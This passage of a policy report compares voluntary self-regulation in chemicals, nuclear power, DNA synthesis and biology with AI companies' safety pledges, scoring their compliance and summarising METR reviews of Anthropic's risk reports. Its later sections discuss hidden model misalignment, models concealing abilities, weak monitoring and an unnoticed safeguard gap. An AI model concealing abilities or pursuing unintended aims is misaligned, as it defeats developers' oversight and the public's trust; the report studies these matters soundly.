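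The charity had a stake in this result, since it wanted governments to stop treating regulation as a last resort. It also relied on existing reports of uneven quality, and could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures. For most schemes, nobody could tell whether they had caused any change. But Coglianese and Nash, who had no such campaign to support, found a similar pattern and concluded that even successful programmes usually have small effects.

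Thirty-four per cent of the schemes that operated alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, achieved a medium or high score on every measure the RSPB could assess, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Governments may have chosen easier problems for the first group, so the gap does not prove that the legal threat caused the better results. However, the theory that companies restrain themselves to forestall a law would predict such a gap.

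Experience in Mexico suggests that promises may not make up for weak law. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme that Mexican regulators chose for leather tanneries because they could not enforce binding rules. The weak institutions that had made the rules futile also undermined the programme. Chile, whose environmental regulator was fairly strong, had more success with agreements that included clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties.

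Participation is a problem even for well-designed programmes. Coglianese and Nash describe a paradox in which programmes offering the greatest benefits attract the fewest members, because governments demand more in return. The EPA's Performance Track rewarded environmental leaders with publicity and fewer inspections. At its peak in 2008 it had about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. The agency's inspector general found that some members broke the law or released toxic chemicals more than the average for their sector.

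The effects of voluntary programmes can also fade. Climate Wise, a programme that encouraged companies to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions, seems to have changed their behaviour for at most one or two years. When the US Department of Energy let companies report their own emissions to a voluntary register without careful checks, some reported reductions while their total emissions grew.

Some programmes work better than others partly because of their design. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. They found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules improved members' environmental performance more, and that well-run programmes also improved members' financial performance. This supports Amodei's hope that responsible practices can pay for themselves. But a company must join a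 demanding programme to benefit from it, and the paradox of participation suggests that many will not join.

### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem closer to AI's, because a single customer could do enormous harm by ordering the genes of a dangerous virus and building it. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members check each ordered gene against a database of dangerous pathogens, check who the customers are, and look more closely at suspicious orders. The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

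That would be excellent coverage for a pollution programme, since four-fifths of an industry can make most of the possible cuts. It is much less reassuring here, because a buyer whom a member turns away needs to find only one supplier that does not screen. Non-members also save the cost of screening, so they can undercut members. Screening still helps, because it stops careless buyers, creates records and makes determined buyers work harder. AI pledges have the same gap for open-weight models.

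Some suppliers have wanted governments to close this gap. A 2024 American framework was meant to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, though it would not have bound private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. The case shows that an industry can agree on a useful security measure, and design much of it, before any law requires it. But the consortium has only its reputation to get the remaining suppliers to join.

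### What AI developers have and lack

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later wrote that successful programmes face outside pressure, check compliance clearly and impartially, and have a forum for revising their rules. The RSPB adds measurable targets and penalties for members that fall short. INPO also benefited from having few members and little competition.

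| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few companies | No | Yes | Yes, but others can release open-weight models |
| Little competition | No | Yes | No |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Common, measurable standards | No | Mostly | Few |
| Checks by outsiders | No | Yes, by peers and the regulator | Some, and recent |
| Penalty for falling short | Expulsion, never used | Higher insurance costs, possible shutdown | Mainly loss of reputation |

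AI developers are few enough for their leaders to know each other, and a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws on all of them. This gives them a reason to press a careless rival to take more care, as it did the chemical and nuclear companies. The reason is weaker in AI because the careless rival may be ahead of the others. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so the company at fault bears only part of the harm.

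Outside checks are the condition that developers could most easily meet voluntarily. The audits that six companies accepted in the 2026 White House accord are a step beyond early Responsible Care, in which companies assessed themselves. Experience with certification suggests that auditors should examine results, such as whether a model's safeguards stop attacks, as well as whether the company has a policy. King and Lenox argue that the people who check must be both informed and independent, and that someone must be able to act on what they find.

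The enforcer need not be a government, since companies can give outsiders a legal claim by contract, as clothing brands did in the Bangladesh factory-safety agreements. But INPO was backed by an agency that could close a nuclear plant. An improvised order like the one that froze Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a poor substitute for a regulator whose actions companies can anticipate.

The RSPB advises against relying on voluntary schemes when success depends on nearly everyone taking part, or when the risks are serious and either irreversible or poorly understood. The worst risks of AI fit this description. For lesser harms, such as fraud or unreliable products, a programme that improves most companies' behaviour a little may be well worth having.

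Researchers would not have learned that Responsible Care had disappointed if a law had not forced both members and non-members to report their pollution. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them. If a law required AI developers to publish how often their safeguards fail, outsiders could see whether the companies that made promises did better than those that did not, and developers could still choose their own precautions.

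## Historical cases in which scientists and engineers restrained their own work

A few groups of scientists have gone further than the voluntary programmes for factories, which asked companies to do the same work more cleanly. These scientists agreed to stop some experiments, or to stop publishing the results, because they feared the consequences.

### Leo Szilard and the secret of fission

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in New York, learned that uranium nuclei can split. He had worried for years that a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split more nuclei, might power an enormous bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from the physicists' papers and later interviews.

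Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to the idea with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March, as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, experiments at Columbia showed that fission releases neutrons. Fermi gave way to the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers.

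Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme to laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Each laboratory would send its papers to a journal to establish the date of its discoveries, but the journal would not print them until publication was safe. Meanwhile, the laboratories would share manuscripts with each other. Physicists in Britain and Washington promised to cooperate, and so did Niels Bohr, who doubted that the scheme would work.

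Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to join the pact. They strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others broke it, the French could lose credit and funding. They also expected the Germans to find out anyway, and an inaccurate American press release had led them to think the main facts were already public. Columbia gave up and published, so one laboratory's refusal had ended the pact within weeks. The next French paper, which estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons, led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the pact more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

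Szilard kept urging physicists to withhold their fission research. In April 1940 a US government committee left the decision about secrecy to the physicists. Two months later, two researchers at Berkeley published the first step toward making plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Other physicists protested, and Gregory Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took over during the war and wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946.

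The secrecy may have mattered. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the result, but agreed to keep it secret when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

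This was restraint toward an enemy, however, and it did not slow the physicists' research. Many of them hoped that their own side would build the bomb first. Their agreement resembles AI companies protecting their model weights from a hostile state more than it resembles rivals agreeing to slow down.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread cancer and urged Berg to stop. Berg at first saw no real danger but postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made it much easier to combine DNA from different species into what is called recombinant DNA. Worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice.

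In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

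Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague complain of a "closed shop", in which the Americans got the first interesting results and then discouraged others from using the technique. Those behind in AI could make the same complaint about a leader that proposes a pause.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, almost a third of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. A large majority voted in favour, but Cohen, Joshua Lederberg and James Watson voted against, although Watson had signed the moratorium letter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and could refuse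 money to anyone who ignored them. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA research. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but apparently always did, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which studied the episode for lessons for AI safety. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time and then set up its own review board. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry grow there.

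According to *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), the scientists won public trust by openly raising the alarm about their own work. They were also protecting their freedom to do that work, because many feared that politicians would write worse rules. Agreement was easier because the organisers left out the most divisive subjects, such as military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. The organisers considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss those wider questions.

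The agreement was already under commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a breach of the NIH rules during the race to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legitimately avoided the restrictions by building an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict.

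The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Berg and most later scientists concluded that the feared dangers had not existed, while *Scientific slop* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific publishing, attributes the relaxation to competition. Both explanations may be right, so nobody knows whether the restraint would have lasted if the danger had been real. Grace found it unclear whether the scientists would have halted a large part of their field. They tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who first raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work. AI developers who judge the safety of their own models face the same temptation to explain away their worries.

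### Bird flu, edited babies and mirror bacteria

Influenza researchers followed the 1974 example in January 2012, when Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1, a deadly bird flu, spread more easily among mammals. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board had already asked journals to leave out the details.

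The researchers extended the pause to a year, and no laboratory is known to have broken it. During that time, both studies appeared in full and governments discussed safety rules. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 but said that those who depended on US funding should wait for the US government's conditions, which it issued the next month. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some of this work until 2017. The voluntary pause gave governments time to act, but they still had not settled how to govern this research.

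Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants will inherit. The CRISPR technique made this far easier after 2012, and in 2015 scientists publicly asked colleagues not to attempt it in people before addressing questions of safety and ethics. *Trust in Science* notes that some of these scientists had also led the call for restraint in the 1970s and presented Asilomar as their precedent. Most researchers gave up little, because they could still use CRISPR in animals and in treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on.

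In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) calls this a governance failure, especially because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison, but neither the law nor professional opinion had protected the children. When scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues thought it unnecessary or unhelpful. Commercial interest has grown since then, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

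The most recent warning came in December 2024, when 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to digest them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance. The warning was unusually early, as the scientists thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells and gave up that goal.

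They also asked funders not to pay for such work. Participants at a February 2025 meeting to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary repeated the call, and conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year discussed which research should be off limits. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, and researchers disagree about whether they should be allowed to build larger parts, such as a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. Researchers give up little today by not pursuing a mirror cell, because that goal is still distant, but restraint will be harder to maintain if building one becomes cheap.

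### Attempts at restraint in AI

In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Executives had valued it at $9 million, though internal emails showed they hoped for much more. In June Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

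Google's promise needed only the agreement of its management, which faced employees whom rivals would gladly have hired. This supports Amodei's argument that staff can push a company toward responsible practices. But other companies took over the work, and in February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google removed it from its principles without needing the consent of the employees who had won it. Hassabis and a colleague explained in a company post that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

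In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. No leading developer paused in response. The institute asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the important developers, but it offered companies no conditional pledge to sign.

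The letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed within days, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, but not the heads of the leading developers. Employees of AI companies tried again to influence their industry with a joint statement in July 2026.

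### What helps scientists to hold back

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* is Loke's study of the conditions that make self-governance more likely. During a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Loke gathered 20 possible cases from internet searches, reading on self-governance and suggestions from colleagues. Loke spent an hour or two researching each case, then rated whether private actors had led it, whether it dealt with harm to third parties and whether it involved a technology. Seven cases seemed similar enough to AI, but Loke dropped one for lack of information.

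The physicists' secrecy and Asilomar were the most successful of the remaining six. Efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology failed. Five conditions seemed to help:

- People see the danger as real.
- The government seems likely to step in if they do nothing.
- The field is small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort.
- Respected scientists support it.

Loke calls the ratings highly subjective and notes that many of the cases come from biotechnology. Loke also wanted to rate how much the participants' interests conflicted, but could not find enough information in the time available. This is a serious gap when applying the cases to AI, where conflicting interests are the main obstacle.

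The table applies the five conditions to the cases in this section.

| Case | Danger seemed real | Threat of regulation | Small field | Gatekeepers helped | Leading scientists agreed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Divided | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held until the state took over |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Held for seven months, then rules |
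| Bird flu, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Held for a year |
| Gene editing, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Distant | Little | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Too early to judge |
| Google weapons pledge, 2018 | Yes | No | One company | No | Staff pressure | Dropped in 2025 |
| Six-month AI pause, 2023 | Partly | Little | Yes | No | Divided | No leading developer paused |
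| Superintelligence ban, 2025 | Partly | Little | Yes | No | Divided | No ban |

The list explains much of the difference between these cases. Many of the same physicists took part in the 1939 and 1940 attempts, but by the second, Germany was overrunning France and the journals were enforcing the plan. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. In gene editing, by contrast, the technique was cheap and thousands of laboratories could use it, so no gatekeeper controlled everyone's access.

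A small field is clearly not enough for restraint to succeed, since the 2023 pause letter failed even though only a handful of companies could then have trained a model beyond GPT-4. The letter differed from the successful cases in two ways that are missing from Loke's list. In 1974 and 2012, the people who asked for a pause would have to stop their own work, whereas most of those who signed the 2023 letter were asking others to stop. The earlier cases also required much less sacrifice. The biologists delayed certain experiments for some months and the physicists delayed publication, while an AI developer that paused might have lost customers, investors and its lead. These explanations come from hindsight, though, and with nine cases and seven conditions it is easy to find a pattern that fits.

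### Whether Asilomar is a fair model for AI

The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents the conference as a lesson for AI. The obvious objection is that the biologists worked in a small academic field on public money, with little profit at stake. The business news site Quartz points out that a few powerful companies used to secrecy drive generative AI. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicated them. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, thought that a voluntary consensus in biology would be far harder to reach in 2004 than in 1975, because there were more researchers and more intense commercial competition.

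Defenders of the comparison can reply that frontier AI is a smaller field in the relevant sense, because the leaders of fewer than a dozen companies could agree on a pause in one meeting. Asilomar involved commercial interests too, since two of the scientists who signed the moratorium letter had a patent application under way a few months later. Companies also followed the NIH guidelines even though nobody could force them to.

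The reply about numbers is strong, at least for the most expensive models, though open-weight releases weaken it. The reply about money is less convincing. Cohen and Boyer could delay some experiments and still get their patent, so the moratorium did not force them to choose between caution and profit. Companies accepted the guidelines when the industry was young and the rules were loosening, and Genentech avoided the most burdensome ones. By contrast, an AI company that stops training its next model gives up the product itself.

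The biologists also had the NIH, which could enforce rules by withholding grants. The nearest equivalents in AI are the suppliers of chips and cloud computing, which could sell only to customers that follow safety rules. But a supplier loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away, whereas the NIH could refuse one laboratory and give the money to another.

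## How AI companies score against their own promises

Observers could tell fairly easily whether biologists were keeping the 1974 moratorium, because anyone who broke it would have wanted to publish the results. AI companies' promises mostly concern work that outsiders never see, so people who score those promises must rely on what the companies disclose or persuade the companies to give them access.

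### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises covered models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies intended to keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect.

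In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores.

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangers before release, with outside experts (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
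| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with great challenges such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

Companies scored an average of 52 or 53 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

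The average score for model weights is uncertain because the paper gives two different scores for Palantir, a data analysis firm. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the detailed scores give it full marks. Full marks for Palantir would raise the average to 23 per cent, which is still poor, and leave ten companies at zero.

### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each indicator directly from the commitments. They drew three indicators from the promise on model weights: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. Anthropic earned the first two points by describing its security controls and insider-risk programme. It missed the third because its policy described tools for managing access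 but didn't specify that they restricted access to the weights. Amazon earned one point, for describing how its cloud service secures weights.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as a general commitment to "protecting children". Meta earned that point by working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

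Companies did best on promises that demanded little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger named in the commitments, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The high score for marking AI-generated content is inflated, because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent.

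### What a zero means, and what a one means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since only the promise on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it kept its security measures private to avoid helping thieves. Some signers hardly trained models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

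Secrecy is only a partial excuse, however, because for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point. Companies have even less reason to keep rewards for reporting flaws secret, since these work only if outsiders know about them, but eight companies scored zero on those too.

A score of one can also mislead. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledge, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.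 For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of some flaws but not of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Wang and colleagues later gave all three a point for covering AI systems in their reward programmes.

The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would have outside experts test its models, but it had already done this with GPT-4 before releasing it that March. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they did to fulfil each promise. These reports would help show what the signers had changed, though a company could still present old plans as new ones.

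The study is therefore good evidence of what the companies disclosed, but weaker evidence of what they did. Its finding on compliance is still serious. The pledge was supposed to earn the public's trust, yet more than a year later the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

### Early signers and members of the club

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

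These comparisons are nearly the same, because all six members were among the seven first signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. This suggests that early signing matters less than whatever the six members have in common, though one company is weak evidence.

Membership in the forum directly raised companies' scores on two of the 30 indicators. Both concern sharing information with other companies, which is part of the forum's purpose, so members earned both points. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and non-members is still about 30 percentage points, down from about 34. The forum has also published technical reports to help companies carry out their commitments, which may have raised scores on other indicators.

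Selection probably explains more. The members are among the largest developers, with safety staff, lawyers and a habit of publishing long technical documents. Amazon and Meta joined the forum only in May 2024, seven months before the cutoff for evidence, so they are unlikely to owe most of their points to it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Scoring Amazon and Meta before and after they joined would be a better test, as it was for factories in Responsible Care, but the researchers scored each company only once.

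### The frameworks promised in Seoul

A more international group of 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI from the United States.

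Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and the company was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This promise was more specific than most of the White House promises, and anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline.

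At least nine of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit did so on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft. The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge than their timing, because the companies chose their own risk thresholds.

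The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the quality of the frameworks, among other things. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ | C |
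| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | B- | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D- | F | F |

The seven signers' frameworks range from a B- to an F. The signers Z.ai and Mistral did no better than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign. The good grades can't all be credited to the Seoul commitments, since three of the four highest-graded companies had frameworks before Seoul, and by 2026 California's SB 53 required large developers to publish them.

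### How the index works, and how far to trust it

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their White House promises, while the index is meant to judge more broadly whether their practices are responsible. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, used public documents and companies' survey answers to assess 37 indicators in six areas, and gave letter grades with short reasons. A company can keep modest promises and still take too little care, so OpenAI can score 83 per cent on its White House promises but get only a C in the index.

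The companies got their worst grades for existential safety, which covers their preparations to keep control of much more powerful AI. The panel called their efforts "entirely inadequate". Some reviewers doubted methods for catching a misbehaving model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

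The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Its review panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers' independence from the companies matters more, but they may share the institute's view of how much companies should do. An F for existential safety partly reflects a judgement that nobody yet knows how to control superhuman AI. A reader who thinks such AI is far away could accept every fact in the index and still give higher grades.

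eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades also don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. Information sharing has ten of the 37 indicators, more than any other area, so a company that discloses more has an advantage over an equally careful one that discloses less.

The institute hopes that public grades will press companies to improve. There is some sign that companies are disclosing more. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But of the eight companies graded in both that edition and the next, only Meta improved its overall grade. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse grades, and the other three stayed the same. Two editions are too few to establish a trend, and reviewers may become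 stricter as models become more dangerous. However, Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments also found that public review did little to change what people did.

### Reviews from the inside

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. These four companies also had the best grades in the July index, so the developers that most need inspection may be less likely to volunteer for it.

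METR has reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its own risks several times. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not do such work. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people inside the company used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

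In August 2026 Anthropic published a second report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026). One part deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

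Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That is a worrying reason to agree, because it will weaken as the models become more capable.

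The reviewers could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The version they read also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring only published documents would therefore have been too generous to Anthropic on this point, whereas Wang and colleagues risked being too harsh by treating silence as failure.

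Even the company may not know that a safeguard has failed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, an automatic filter, had an eleven-month gap in its coverage that the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk from chemical and biological weapons because of the gap. During those months, an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had such a filter would not have found the gap.

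The October review still fell short of a full inspection. Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their work as relatively lightweight, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the report's reasoning much better than its facts. Anthropic could also veto the review or remove any part of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments, but readers can't verify this.

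METR had much wider access for its next assessment, published in November, shortly after Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. That judgement bears directly on whether a safety framework is working, and an outsider would struggle to reach it from published documents.

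The wider access made the results harder for anyone else to check. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern in a race. METR could publish its main conclusions and report that the redactions mattered. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

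## What happened to AI companies' promises when they became costly

Auditors often score a promise before the company has had to give up much to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of what happens later, because the company has published every version and its staff have argued publicly about the changes.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that Anthropic's models would need as they became more dangerous. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing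 catastrophic harm" without precautions that kept the risk acceptable.

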